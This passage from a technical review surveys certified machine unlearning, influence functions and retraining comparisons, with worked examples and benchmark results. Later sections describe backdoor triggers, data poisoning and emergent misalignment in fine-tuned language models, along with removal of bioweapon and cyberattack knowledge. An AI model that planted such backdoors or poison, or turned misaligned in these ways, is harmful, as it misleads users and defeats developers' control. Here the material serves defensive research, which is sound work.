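Koloskova and colleagues drop the Newton step altogether. They scale the original weights down to length C₀ if they are longer, and then fine-tune on the retained data with noise:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\gamma\bigl(\mathrm{clip}(g_t)+\lambda\theta_t\bigr)+\xi_t$$

Here γ is the learning rate and g_t is a gradient on retained data, which clipping shortens to length C₁ if it is longer. λ is now the strength of weight decay, and ξ_t is fresh Gaussian noise. After enough noisy steps, ordinary fine-tuning on the retained data can continue without weakening the certificate.

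To see why this works for any loss, compare a run that starts from the original model with one that starts from the retrained model. They begin at most 2C₀ apart, and each step's gradients can push them at most a further 2γC₁ apart. Without weight decay, the noise therefore has to hide a gap of at most 2(C₀ + γC₁T) after *T* steps. Spreading the job over *T* steps reduces the noise needed at each one, and Koloskova and colleagues prove that a variance of

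$$\sigma^2=\frac{9\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2T}\,(C_0+\gamma C_1T)^2$$

is enough. The proof uses no Hessian, no convexity and no smoothness, so ReLU networks qualify. Every quantity in the formula is one that the developer sets, whereas Zhang and colleagues have to guess *L* and *M*.

The experiments used ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, which give a meaningful certificate, and removed a random 10% of the data. On CIFAR-10, the method brought a network with 20,000 weights to 40% accuracy in 10 epochs (passes through the data) and to 50% in 23. Retraining took 18 and 30 epochs, and output perturbation followed by fine-tuning took 12 and 25. The saving was smaller for a small network trained on top of a frozen ResNet-18, whose features came from public data. It reached 60% accuracy on CIFAR-100 in 32 epochs, compared with 34 for retraining.

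These savings probably do not come from reusing the original model. Dolgova and Stich (2026) point out in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* that the guarantee holds for any two starting points, including random weights. If noisy fine-tuning from the original model reaches a target accuracy in 99% of runs, then at ε = 1 the same number of steps from random weights can miss it in at most about 2.7% of runs. But training from random weights on only the retained data is itself a form of retraining. So if the method beats standard retraining by a wide margin, most of the savings come from a faster training procedure.

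In one of Koloskova and colleagues' runs, the learning rate is 0.01 and the weight decay is 50, so each noisy step halves the weights. After 30 steps, the direct contribution of the original weights has shrunk by a factor of about a billion. Accuracy falls almost to zero, then overtakes that of retraining after about one epoch of ordinary fine-tuning. They take the quick recovery as a sign that the network kept useful information. Given how much the original weights' contribution has shrunk, a good starting point for training seems the likelier explanation.

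The noise also grows relative to the maximum gradient as networks get larger. Noise with standard deviation σ on each of *d* weights has a length of about σ√d, while the clipped gradient has a maximum length that doesn't depend on *d*. Dolgova and Stich applied noisy fine-tuning to ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% and had not recovered after 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. They also prove a minimum noise level for this method, but only within the existing style of proof, so a better analysis might show that less noise is enough.

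The proposed remedy divides the weights into blocks and adds noise to one block at a time, which disturbs the network less at each step. It also replaces the worst-case starting distance, 2C₀, with an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained models. With both changes, removing one CIFAR-10 class left a network with 83.4% test accuracy, compared with 86.1% for retraining, and took under a minute instead of 46 minutes.

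The argument about random starting points also doesn't apply when the actual distance is used, because the guarantee no longer covers them. But the certificate then depends on an estimate of that distance, which Dolgova and Stich get from ten pairs of training runs. The two runs in each pair use the same random seeds, but only one includes a given set of examples. If all ten distances fall below some value, the chance that the next one exceeds it could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Dolgova and Stich use a cautious value and state that the guarantee is conditional on it. The developer also has to repeat the calibration when the kind of deletion changes much, so retraining once would take less computation for a single batch of harmful data.

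### Other certificates from 2026

A network can seem to have forgotten something and then regain it after a small change to its weights. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 works, derives a limit on how much a model can recover this way. It also shows that the limit carries over from a model that never saw the data to one with a removal certificate. This result uses the same e^ε factor, so it too needs a small ε.

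Several of the year's certificates for Newton steps cover only convex losses. Doikov and Koloskova shape the noise to fit the Hessian instead of adding the same amount in every direction, but prove their results for convex problems. The Newton results of Heinzler and colleagues and of Regehr and colleagues assume strong convexity, as does *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026), which deals with a long series of deletions. It distinguishes between a developer who may keep a hidden, noise-free model and start the next update from it, and one who must start from the published noisy model.

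## How closely updated networks match retrained ones

Researchers have no useful error bound for deep networks, so they have to test removal directly. They leave out some examples, retrain, and compare the retrained network with a formula's prediction. They usually compare outputs, such as the loss on a test image, because networks with very different weights can behave alike.

The usual measure is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers draw many random forget sets of the same size, retrain without each one, and record how much the loss on a test example changes. They then rank the forget sets twice, once by the actual change and once by the predicted change. The score is the correlation between the two rankings, averaged over test examples. It is 1 if the rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic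 and colleagues, 2026) used 300 retrained networks for each size of forget set.

Predictions can score highly and still be the wrong size. If every prediction were exactly half the actual change, the score would still be 1, but an update based on those predictions would leave half the influence in place. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that influence functions with an approximate Hessian often give good rankings but get the scale wrong by a large factor. They correct the scale without retraining, by choosing the multiplier that brings the approximate inverse closest to undoing the true Hessian on the training gradients.

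### Differences between random seeds

Because retrained networks vary with the random seed, there is a limit to how accurate any prediction can be. If *f* is an output of the retrained network and f̂ is the prediction, the average squared error over seeds is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat f-f)^2\bigr]=\bigl(\hat f-\mathbb{E}[f]\bigr)^2+\operatorname{Var}(f)$$

The second term remains even if the prediction matches the average retrained network exactly.

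The test loss can vary much more between random seeds than it changes when one example is deleted. Suppose the loss has a standard deviation of 0.1 across seeds, and deleting an example changes the average loss by 0.01. Even with 800 networks trained on each version of the data, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.005, half the size of the effect.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues found this problem in a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. They predicted the effect of deleting a single example by differentiating through training, and used independent seeds for the original and retrained networks. The correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero for individual runs, but approached 0.9 when they averaged over several hundred seeds.

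Comparing only average outputs can also miss changes in how much retrained networks vary. In an artificial regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found an example whose removal barely moved the average prediction but made the retrained networks disagree much more. They also ranked random forget sets by their effects on the average output and on its variance. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by only 8% for the concrete data and 11% for MNIST digits, about what would be expected by chance. Of the methods they tested, only differentiation through training predicted the changes in variance well. Such changes could matter when a harmful behaviour appears in only some training runs.

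Influence estimates also vary between seeds. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) compared networks that differed only in their starting weights, the order of their training data or their batch size. The influence scores for the same 200 test examples were very sensitive to all three.

### The question that influence functions answer

In 2021, Basu, Pope and Feizi reported in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* that influence functions were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. Accuracy also depended on whether training used weight decay, and it varied a lot between test examples. Mlodozeniec and colleagues object that this work didn't account for the randomness of training, so noise may explain some of the errors. Noise can't explain all of them, since influence functions underestimate the effect of removing examples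 even in logistic regression when there are many parameters per example.

In 2022, Bae and colleagues argued in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that the estimates answer a different question from retraining. Starting from the trained network, how would the parameters change if we raised the loss on the forget set while keeping the network's predictions on the training data, and its parameters, close to what they are now? For squared error, the answer minimises

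$$\frac12\sum_{i\in F\cup R}\bigl(f(x_i;\theta)-f(x_i;\hat\theta)\bigr)^2-\sum_{i\in F}\ell_i(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2$$

This answer is called the proximal Bregman response function. The first term of its objective compares the new predictions with the old ones, whereas retraining would compare the new predictions with the labels.

For a linear model trained to its exact minimum, the two questions have the same answer if λ equals the strength of the training penalty. In the averaging example from the first section, the trained value is 4 and we want to remove the number 10. To answer the new question, we minimise 2(θ − 4)² − ½(θ − 10)², which gives θ = 2, the same as retraining. The influence function gives 2.5, a linear approximation to this answer.

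Retraining a deep network without an example can give a very different result from adjusting the trained network to remove it, with a penalty for moving away from the trained weights. Retraining starts from random weights and may end at a different minimum. Bae and colleagues found that influence functions approximated the adjusted network well and the retrained one poorly. They argue that influence functions are still useful for finding influential or mislabelled examples. But a developer can compute an influence function accurately and still end up with a network unlike the retrained one.

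### Differentiating through training

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid the problem of random seeds by predicting what would have happened to one particular network. They fix its starting weights, the order of its batches and every other source of randomness. The trained network then depends only on the weight wᵢ that multiplies each example's loss, which is 1 in normal training and 0 if the example is left out. If f(w) is the resulting loss on a test example, they predict the effect of removing the forget set *F* from the derivatives at w = 1:

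$$f(\text{without }F)\approx f(\mathbf{1})-\sum_{i\in F}\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}$$

They compute these derivatives by going backwards through training, starting with the gradient of the test loss with respect to the final parameters. At each training step, they record how the test loss would respond to a small change in the weight of each example in the batch, then use the chain rule to get the gradient with respect to the parameters one step earlier. Adding up the records for each example gives the derivatives for all training examples at once. This is an exact form of the unrolled differentiation described earlier.

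The table shows the correlations between predicted and actual losses for random forget sets.

| Experiment | Training | Removed | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | ResNet-9 image classifier on CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.96 |
| Same | Instruction tuning of the language model Gemma-2B | 1% | 0.97 |
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.91 |
| Same | ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 5% | 0.78 |
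| Same | Fine-tuning of a 92-million-parameter language model | 1% or 5% | above 0.99 |

Ilyas and Engstrom compared their method with two older, common approximations of influence functions, TRAK and EK-FAC, which did much worse. TRAK and EK-FAC reached a correlation of only about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B. Their predictions were also wrong in size by orders of magnitude, while Ilyas and Engstrom's were about the right size.

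Predictions become less accurate as the forget set grows, because a linear approximation gets worse further from the original data. On CIFAR-10, 5% of the data is 2,500 images, and a correlation of 0.78 means the predictions explain roughly 60% of the variation between forget sets. In the small language model, 5% was only about 100 passages, and every run started from the same pretrained weights. Fine-tuning may also be easier to predict because it is usually more stable.

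### What the predictions cost

Each test output requires its own backward calculation, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the network. If a developer already has a forget set, retraining therefore takes less computation and gives every output exactly. The derivatives are more useful for comparing many possible forget sets, or for finding the training examples responsible for one output.

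The method also predicts outputs without producing an updated network. A forward version of the calculation, which Chen and colleagues use for another purpose, can estimate how the parameters would shift. A developer could apply that shift as an update, but these experiments tested only the predicted losses.

Chen and colleagues try to reduce the computation needed when there are many test outputs. A single backward calculation can measure influence on any weighted sum of test losses, so they measure it for a limited number of sums and use the results to estimate the influence on each test loss. For 500 CIFAR-10 test images and 1% of the training data removed, 100 well-chosen sums gave a correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.91 for the full 500 calculations.

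With the same 100 measurements, a second version of their method recovered about 97% of the total squared influence in the 500 × 50,000 table of test and training images, but its correlation with retraining was only 0.34. The overall figure is misleading because a few test images with very large influences account for most of the total, so the method can recover almost all of it while predicting poorly for a typical image.

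Differentiating through training also requires the training procedure to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight should roughly double the effect. Many standard procedures aren't smooth. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which introduced the backward calculation that Ilyas and Engstrom use, modifies training to make it smooth and applies the method to models with up to 2 billion parameters.

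Ilyas and Engstrom found that training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point is often enough. This fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that networks are most sensitive to small changes at the very beginning of training. However, the predictions then leave out whatever the forget set contributed during those first steps.

### Why high accuracy on random forget sets is not a guarantee

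Harmful examples may resemble each other much more than random ones do. In *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, Gunn (2026) warns that adding up the effects of individual examples can work well for random deletions but badly when many closely related examples are deleted. Computing the derivatives exactly doesn't prevent this. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, for linear models, differentiating through a long enough training run gives the ordinary influence function, so this method has the same problem with duplicates.

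The derivatives also can't show when training without the removed examples would reach a different minimum, as it does for some runs in the earlier two-valley example.

We can improve a linear prediction by adding higher-order terms. In the averaging example, let *v* be the fraction of the number 10 that we remove, so that v = 0 keeps it and v = 1 deletes it. The average is then

$$\theta(v)=\frac{16-10v}{4-v}=4-1.5v-0.375v^2-0.094v^3-\dots$$

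The correct value at v = 1 is 2. The linear term gives 2.5, adding the quadratic term gives 2.125, and adding the cubic term gives 2.03.

With many training examples, the higher-order terms also include interactions between examples. For instance, the quadratic terms capture the overlap between pairs of duplicates. But a million examples have about a trillion quadratic coefficients, too many to compute and store one by one. Gunn's method estimates their combined effect by calculating the higher derivatives of training along random directions.

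For an error of about ε, the method multiplies training computation, storage and computation per prediction by roughly 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, so an error of 0.1 would require about 100 times as much of each. Gunn proves a bound that holds with high probability for any forget set of a fixed size, including a set of near-duplicates, and the developer doesn't have to choose the test output in advance.

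The proof applies to non-convex losses, but it assumes that the terms shrink quickly enough as their order increases, a condition Gunn calls stability. A training run that starts near the boundary between two valleys would violate this condition, because a small change in the data can then greatly change the result. Gunn found that stability held in a small set of experiments with microgpt, a tiny language model. This is little evidence about large networks, so a developer who wants to rely on the bound would have to check the condition for their particular network and output.

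### Staged training breaks the target even for a convex loss

Developers usually train language models in stages, for example on general text, then instructions, then examples of safe behaviour. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that influence functions computed from the final model don't account for when the model saw each example, which makes them less accurate for staged training.

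Yu, He and colleagues prove in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) that the order of the training stages can prevent some removal methods from reliably reaching the retrained model. Their theorem covers what they call local methods, which use only gradients on the forget set. The most common is gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes the parameters to increase the loss on that set.

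They study linear regression in two stages. Each stage fits one dataset and adds a penalty for moving away from the result of the previous stage:

$$\|X\theta-y\|^2+\mu\,\|\theta-\theta_{\text{previous}}\|^2$$

This loss is strongly convex, so each stage has exactly one solution. But the two orders generally produce different final models, because the second stage partly overwrites the first.

For example, suppose the model is a single number θ that starts at 0, with μ = 1. Dataset A has input 1 and label 0, and dataset B has input 1 and label 3. Training on A and then B gives 1.5, while training on B and then A gives 0.75. If we leave out B and retrain, we get 0 in both cases. To remove B by gradient ascent with a step size of 0.05, we move θ away from 3 so that its distance from 3 grows by 10% at each step:

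| Ascent steps | Trained on A, then B | Trained on B, then A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 0.08 | −1.38 |
| 20 | −7.09 | −12.14 |

Both models pass close to the correct value of 0, one after three steps and the other after seven, so no single number of steps works for both. Someone who doesn't know the order of training can't tell which number to use.

The general proof follows the difference between the two models. If the forget set has *k* examples with inputs X_F, and η is the step size, each ascent step adds (2η/k)X_Fᵀ(X_Fθ − y_F) to the parameters. When we subtract one model's update from the other's, the labels cancel, and the difference *D* after *t* steps is

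$$D_t=\Bigl(I+\frac{2\eta}{k}X_F^\top X_F\Bigr)^{t}D_0$$

The part of D₀ that lies in the span of the forget inputs grows exponentially, and the rest stays the same. Yu and colleagues prove that the growing part is almost never zero if the data come from continuous distributions. With enough test examples, the difference between the two models' predictions eventually grows exponentially too. Once the average squared difference exceeds 4ε, at least one model's predictions must differ from the retrained model's by an average squared error of more than ε.

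The exponential growth comes from gradient ascent, which would eventually carry even a single model arbitrarily far from the retrained one. Staged training contributes the initial difference D₀. This difference alone violates an assumption behind the earlier update formulas, that the trained model minimises the loss on all the data. In the example, the minimiser with a penalty of θ² is 1, and neither order of training reaches it.

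### What the theorem does not rule out

Yu and colleagues exclude methods that use the retained data, methods that change the original training to prepare for removal, and certified methods with stronger assumptions. Their result therefore doesn't apply to a Newton step, which uses the Hessian of the loss on the retained data.

Whether a Newton step works after staged training depends on which gradient it uses. In the example, the retained loss is θ² plus the penalty θ², so its curvature is 4. A Newton step that uses the actual gradient of this loss reaches 0 from both 1.5 and 0.75. The shorter formula, which uses only the forget set's gradient, gives 0.75 and −0.375 from the same starting points, because it assumes the full gradient was zero.

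Even the longer formula can fail if the retained data came in several stages, because retraining in stages wouldn't minimise their combined loss and a Newton step would move towards the wrong model. Differentiating through training takes the order into account, but it still has the usual error of a linear approximation. In the example, it moves each of the two models exactly halfway to 0.

Yu and colleagues conclude that, when a model has been trained in stages, a removal method can have at most two of three properties: using only the forget set, working without knowledge of the training history, and matching the retrained model. This restricts someone who has only downloaded the finished model more than it restricts the developer, who will usually have the retained data and know the order of the stages.

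### The effect of training order in language models

Yu and colleagues also tested five language models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model in four stages, on instructions, facts about fictitious authors, mathematics problems and refusals of unsafe requests. They then tried to remove the refusals, which they chose as a realistic training stage. The other three stages always came in the same order, but the refusals could come first, second, third or last. Retraining without the refusals would therefore give the same model in all four cases, apart from random variation.

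The table shows results for two of the models after one pass of gradient ascent over the refusals. The first column for each model shows how much the average log-probability of refusing fell, so a higher number means more forgetting. The second shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Position of refusals | Llama 8B: forgetting | Llama 8B: mathematics | Qwen 14B: forgetting | Qwen 14B: mathematics |
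|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.9 | −5.2 | 0.1 | +5.9 |
| Second | 7.2 | −9.1 | 1.4 | −7.5 |
| Third | 8.2 | −14.3 | 2.7 | −22.5 |
| Last | 2.9 | −2.2 | −0.9 | +0.7 |

For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the change in mathematics accuracy differed by 28 points between the best and worst orders. For a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy rose by 12 to 36 points in all four cases.

Forgetting was usually slowest when the refusals came last, just before removal, as happened in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. (The other two methods, NPO and SimNPO, are variants of gradient ascent that make smaller updates once a response has become unlikely.) Models that forgot less also tended to keep more of their other abilities, so some of the differences in mathematics may be because the same number of steps removed more from some models than from others. Stopping each model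 at the same level of forgetting might make the differences smaller. But order still mattered for two of the Llama models. Yu and colleagues compared versions of these models that started with almost identical predictions, and they also diverged during removal.

The experiments are weaker evidence about retraining than the theorem is. Yu and colleagues didn't train a model without the refusals, so their results show that the updated models differ from each other but can't show how far each one is from a retrained model. They repeated the experiment with different random seeds only for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The results for each order were consistent across seeds over the first few steps, then varied more. For the larger models, we can't tell how much of the variation comes from the seed.

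The order of training also affected how thoroughly a model forgot. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 40 unsafe requests, each with a refusal and two differently worded answers that complied. They then used gradient ascent to remove one of the two wordings. In four of the six possible training orders, only that wording became less likely. In the remaining two, where the model had learned the removed wording first, the other wording also became less likely than the refusal.

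## Removing poisoned and harmful data from deep networks

Most of the tests described so far removed random or ordinary examples. The effects of harmful examples are often harder to remove because the examples resemble each other and may have changed the network a lot, sometimes because an attacker designed them to. But success is easier to check, since a developer can measure whether the bad behaviour has gone.

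### When the developer knows every poisoned example

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, poisoned 1.5% to 2.5% of a training set, trained a network on it, and gave each removal method the complete list of poisoned examples. They used a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and a version of the language model GPT-2, with 355 million parameters, that judges whether film reviews are positive. They tried four kinds of poison:

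- Targeted poison makes the network misclassify a particular test image.
- A backdoor makes the model give the attacker's answer whenever a trigger word appears.
- Indiscriminate poison lowers accuracy on all test images.
- Gaussian poison adds random noise to training inputs. It barely affects accuracy, but leaves a trace in the weights that the researchers can detect.

Most of the eight removal methods train the network further, for example on the clean data or by gradient ascent on the poisoned examples. None is a Newton step or an influence function. The closest to a second-order method is selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which shrinks weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the retained data. It finds these weights using the Fisher information, a substitute for the Hessian. Each method could use up to 10% of the original training computation.

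No method matched retraining against all four poisons. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ten epochs of removing indiscriminate poison. (SCRUB trains the network to move away from its original outputs on the forget set while keeping them on the retained data.)

| Network | 750 poisoned images | 1,000 | 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 81.7% | 77.2% | 69.6% |
| Further training on clean data | 87.7% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
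| SCRUB | 85.5% | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Further training of the last layers only | 71.2% | 72.7% | 63.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Retrained | 89.2% | 89.2% | 89.2% |

Further training on clean data recovered 80% to 87% of the lost accuracy. SCRUB recovered between half and three quarters of it in Pawelczyk and colleagues' results, although they write that it completely fails against this poison. Training only the last layers made the network worse, and gradient ascent reduced its accuracy to chance.

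Further training was much less effective against targeted poison, even though the network stayed accurate on other images. Gradient ascent reduced the effect of targeted poison on the image classifier but not on GPT-2. A method's success with one poison or model was therefore a poor predictor of its success with another.

To detect Gaussian poison, the researchers measure how strongly the noise they added to each image correlates with the gradient of the loss with respect to that image's pixels. This score should average zero if the noise never entered training. In one run, the average had a magnitude of 0.346 before removal and 0.234 afterwards, so about two thirds of it remained. Most of the removal methods had done well on a standard test of whether the removed examples were still detectable. Because this noise doesn't harm predictions, failing to remove it matters more for privacy than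 for undoing harm.

### Why poison is hard to remove

Pawelczyk and colleagues proposed two explanations and tested them on linear models. One is that poison moves the model much further than the same number of clean examples, so undoing it takes more steps than the budget allows. In logistic regression on ResNet-18 features, removing poison did change the parameters more than removing random images.

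The other explanation is that poison moves the model in directions that the clean data hardly constrain. In a linear regression, the change needed to remove the poison was nearly at right angles to the gradient on clean examples, so further training on those examples did little to undo the poison's effect.

In ridge regression, neither explanation is a problem for a Newton step. If the clean data give no curvature in some direction, the penalty still gives a curvature of λ. Gradient descent moves slowly in that direction when λ is small, but a Newton step divides the gradient by λ and covers the whole distance at once. In logistic regression, a large change can make the step fail, as in the earlier spam-filter example. In a deep network, retraining might also end in a different minimum.

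### Influence-based updates on poisoned networks

*MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) compared 23 unlearning methods, including two updates from *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* by Warnecke and colleagues. The first-order update takes a gradient step, and the second-order update also multiplies the gradient by an inverse Hessian, as an influence function does. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and again assumed that the developer had found all the poison.

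In one test, they swapped labels between pairs of classes. With 2,500 labels swapped, both updates restored test accuracy, but the network still gave many of the poisoned images their false labels. With 5,000 swapped, both updates restored accuracy and also reduced this mislabeling. Oddly, the updates worked better with more poison, which suggests that their success depends heavily on the settings. Warnecke and colleagues had themselves found that no method completely removed the effect of flipped labels, although their first-order update and ordinary fine-tuning both helped.

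In the other test, the researchers created a backdoor by adding a small patch to 5,000 images and relabelling them all as one class. Both updates nearly eliminated the backdoor and kept accuracy high, as did most of the other methods. This is the best evidence here that an influence-based update can remove a harmful behaviour from a deep network.

But the second-order update hardly changed the network when the forget set was clean. On the 1,000 training images with the highest loss, accuracy was 100% for the original network, 99.8% for the updated network, and 67.3% for a retrained network. Block and colleagues' theorem suggests that this happened because a network that fits its training data almost perfectly has almost no gradient on it. The same reasoning would predict little effect on a backdoor that the network has fully learned. One possible explanation for the update's success on backdoors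 is that it used corrected labels, as Warnecke and colleagues' method allows. The gradient on a correct label is large when the network has learned a false one.

Pawelczyk and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wu and colleagues in which influence functions reduced the effect of false connections that an attacker had added to a graph. The survey *SoK* describes a less encouraging test on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues replaced one class with images containing faint noise that stops a network from learning the class properly, then used an influence function to remove those images. When they slightly changed the weights to try to recover the class, the updated network's accuracy differed considerably from a retrained network's.

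### When the developer finds only part of the poison

Goel and colleagues tested how much an incomplete forget set matters by giving the removal methods between 10% and 100% of the manipulated examples. In their backdoor test, they turned a few pixels white in the bottom-right corner of 500 CIFAR-10 images (1% of the training set) and relabelled those images as a single class.

Retraining gave no improvement on images with the trigger until the developer had found more than 80% of the poisoned examples. When the developer has found 80%, 100 poisoned images remain, which is 0.2% of the training data. The researchers saw similar results when they poisoned only 0.2% of the data from the start, so a backdoor needs very few examples.

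A ridge regression shows how this can happen. Suppose one weight *w* responds only to the trigger, *m* poisoned examples push it towards 1, and the penalty is (λ/2)w². The trained weight is

$$w=\frac{m}{m+\lambda}$$

With λ = 10, 500 poisoned examples give a weight of 0.98. Removing 400 of them with an exact update lowers the weight only to 0.91, and removing 490 lowers it to 0.5. A Newton step would calculate each of these values correctly, but the backdoor would remain until nearly all the poisoned examples were removed.

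Some kinds of manipulation have no such sharp threshold. Goel and colleagues also swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs in CIFAR-10, and retraining worked steadily better as the developer found more of the false labels.

SSD removed the backdoor when the developer had found only 10% of the poisoned images. It can succeed where retraining fails because it is not designed to imitate retraining. The backdoor seems to depend on a few weights, and a small sample of the poison is enough to find them. Some of these weights were about 800 times as important for the forget set as for the retained data. In the test with swapped labels, the largest ratio was below 200, and SSD gave no improvement. SSD also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 images without the trigger by about 9 percentage points.

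Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, developed a version of SSD that is less sensitive to outliers and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. A developer still has to choose how strongly to shrink the weights, often without knowing the correct labels for the poisoned examples. Goel and colleagues handled this by giving equal importance to accuracy on ordinary images and the share of forget-set images whose classification changed. With more than two classes, a changed classification may still be wrong. On a medical dataset with only two classes, SCRUB also worked well with a small share of the poison, because moving away from the wrong label leads to the right one.

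### Tracing a language model's behaviour to its training data

Influence functions can also help a developer find the harmful examples. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter language model OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which raised the share of misaligned answers to a separate set of questions from less than 5% to about 45%.

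They calculated each example's influence on this behaviour using an approximate inverse Hessian. They then checked the scores by filtering the data and retraining, with 12 runs for each filtered dataset:

| Examples removed before retraining | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |

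The scores identified examples that contributed more to the misalignment, but removing the highest-scoring fifth reduced it only slightly. Training on a random 5% of the dataset, about 295 examples, produced at least as much misalignment as training on all of it, and removing 20% still leaves 4,720 examples. An update that exactly matched retraining without the most influential fifth would therefore still leave a model that gave misaligned answers about 40% of the time.

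In this case all the fine-tuning examples are bad, so retraining without them gives back the model from before fine-tuning. A developer who kept that model can restore it and doesn't need an update formula. The formula would be useful if the bad examples were mixed with valuable ones, or if the model had been trained further since.

Paulo and colleagues also found that the most influential examples differ between models. Selecting examples with another model's scores usually worked less well than using OLMo's own. They did not find a convincing description of what made an example influential. The highest-scoring advice tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but selecting examples by these qualities changed the misalignment rate less than selecting them by influence.

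*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason not to choose a forget set by appearance alone. In small GPT-2-type models trained on controlled splits of the data, the examples with the highest influence scores were relevant on average, but did not always contain the grammatical feature or fact they were supposed to explain.

Other work also changes the training data or the training process rather than the finished model. *Concept Influence* (2026) ranks misaligned fine-tuning examples and checks the ranking by retraining on filtered data. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) finds examples that promote toxic language and penalises them during training. These results support using influence functions to find bad data, but neither paper tests whether applying an influence-function update to a trained model's parameters would remove the harmful behaviour.

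### A second-order update for language models

McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, do update the parameters directly. If g_F is the average gradient of the loss on the forget text, one step of their method is

$$\theta'=\theta+\eta\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}g_F$$

Here *G* is the Gauss-Newton matrix computed only on the retained text, λ is the damping and η is the step size. The method approximates *G* with a separate, compact matrix for each layer it changes.

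For small changes δ to the parameters, ½δᵀGδ approximates how much the model's outputs change on the retained text. The direction G⁻¹g_F raises the loss on the forget text the most for a given limit on this quantity. For a linear model, it is also the direction of a Newton step towards the retrained model. McKinney and colleagues therefore use the same kind of update both to approximate retraining and to suppress unwanted outputs.

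However, the two purposes require different step sizes. In the averaging example from the first section, the trained value is 4, and a full Newton step removes the number 10 by moving to 2, the retrained value. This raises the loss on the deleted number from 18 to 32 and lowers the loss on the retained numbers from 7 to 1. A step twice as long moves to 0 and raises the loss on the deleted number to 50, which counts as stronger suppression, but it also returns the loss on the retained numbers to 7.

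In their suppression test, McKinney and colleagues took eight steps to reduce a 7-billion-parameter model's knowledge of biological weapons and cyberattacks. On multiple-choice questions (where guessing would give 25%), its accuracy fell from 64.3% to 30.1% in biology and from 44.7% to 27.7% in cybersecurity. Its general-knowledge score fell only from 58.4% to 57.2%. Two earlier methods suppressed the dangerous knowledge about as well, but changed the model's answers to ordinary instructions roughly twice as much.

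The forget texts in this test represent a subject and are not a list of the training examples that taught it to the model, so the test does not compare the updated model with a retrained one. The updated model sometimes produced gibberish on texts about viruses or hacking. A model that had never read the forget texts would probably write fluent sentences, so the gibberish looks more like damage than removal.

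McKinney and colleagues used TOFU, a benchmark of facts about fictitious authors, to compare their method with retraining. A single step achieved a better combination of similarity to the retrained model and general usefulness than earlier methods did. However, these facts are harmless and the researchers added them in a known round of fine-tuning, so they are easier to remove than harmful data spread through pretraining. McKinney and colleagues offer no guarantee for neural networks. Further fine-tuning weakened the suppression, but adding the stored update to the fine-tuned model often restored it.

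These studies of poisoned and harmful data all used research models, mostly on benchmark datasets, and none tested an update on a deployed system.

### What remains after exact removal

As with the cat photograph in the first section, a retrained model may still perform well on a deleted example. Polat and colleagues call the expected loss on a deleted record after retraining the deletion floor. They write it as Φ:

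$$\Phi=\mathbb{E}_{\text{retrained models}}\bigl[\ell(\theta;x_f,y_f)\bigr]$$

Here (x_f, y_f) is the deleted record. A low floor means that retraining leaves the record easy to predict.

One experiment measured how the error on a deleted record varies with the number of similar records left in the data. It used synthetic data with 90 families of similar records and 160 isolated records. Each of 300 trials deleted one family member, retrained the model exactly, and divided the squared error on the deleted record by the original model's average test error. The median ratio was 0.326 when the deleted record had been the only member of its family, 0.041 when one relative remained, and 0.020 when 15 remained.

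A simple inequality explains the drop. For a deleted record *f* and a retained relative *r*,

$$|f_\theta(x_f)-y_f|\le|f_\theta(x_r)-y_r|+|f_\theta(x_f)-f_\theta(x_r)|+|y_r-y_f|$$

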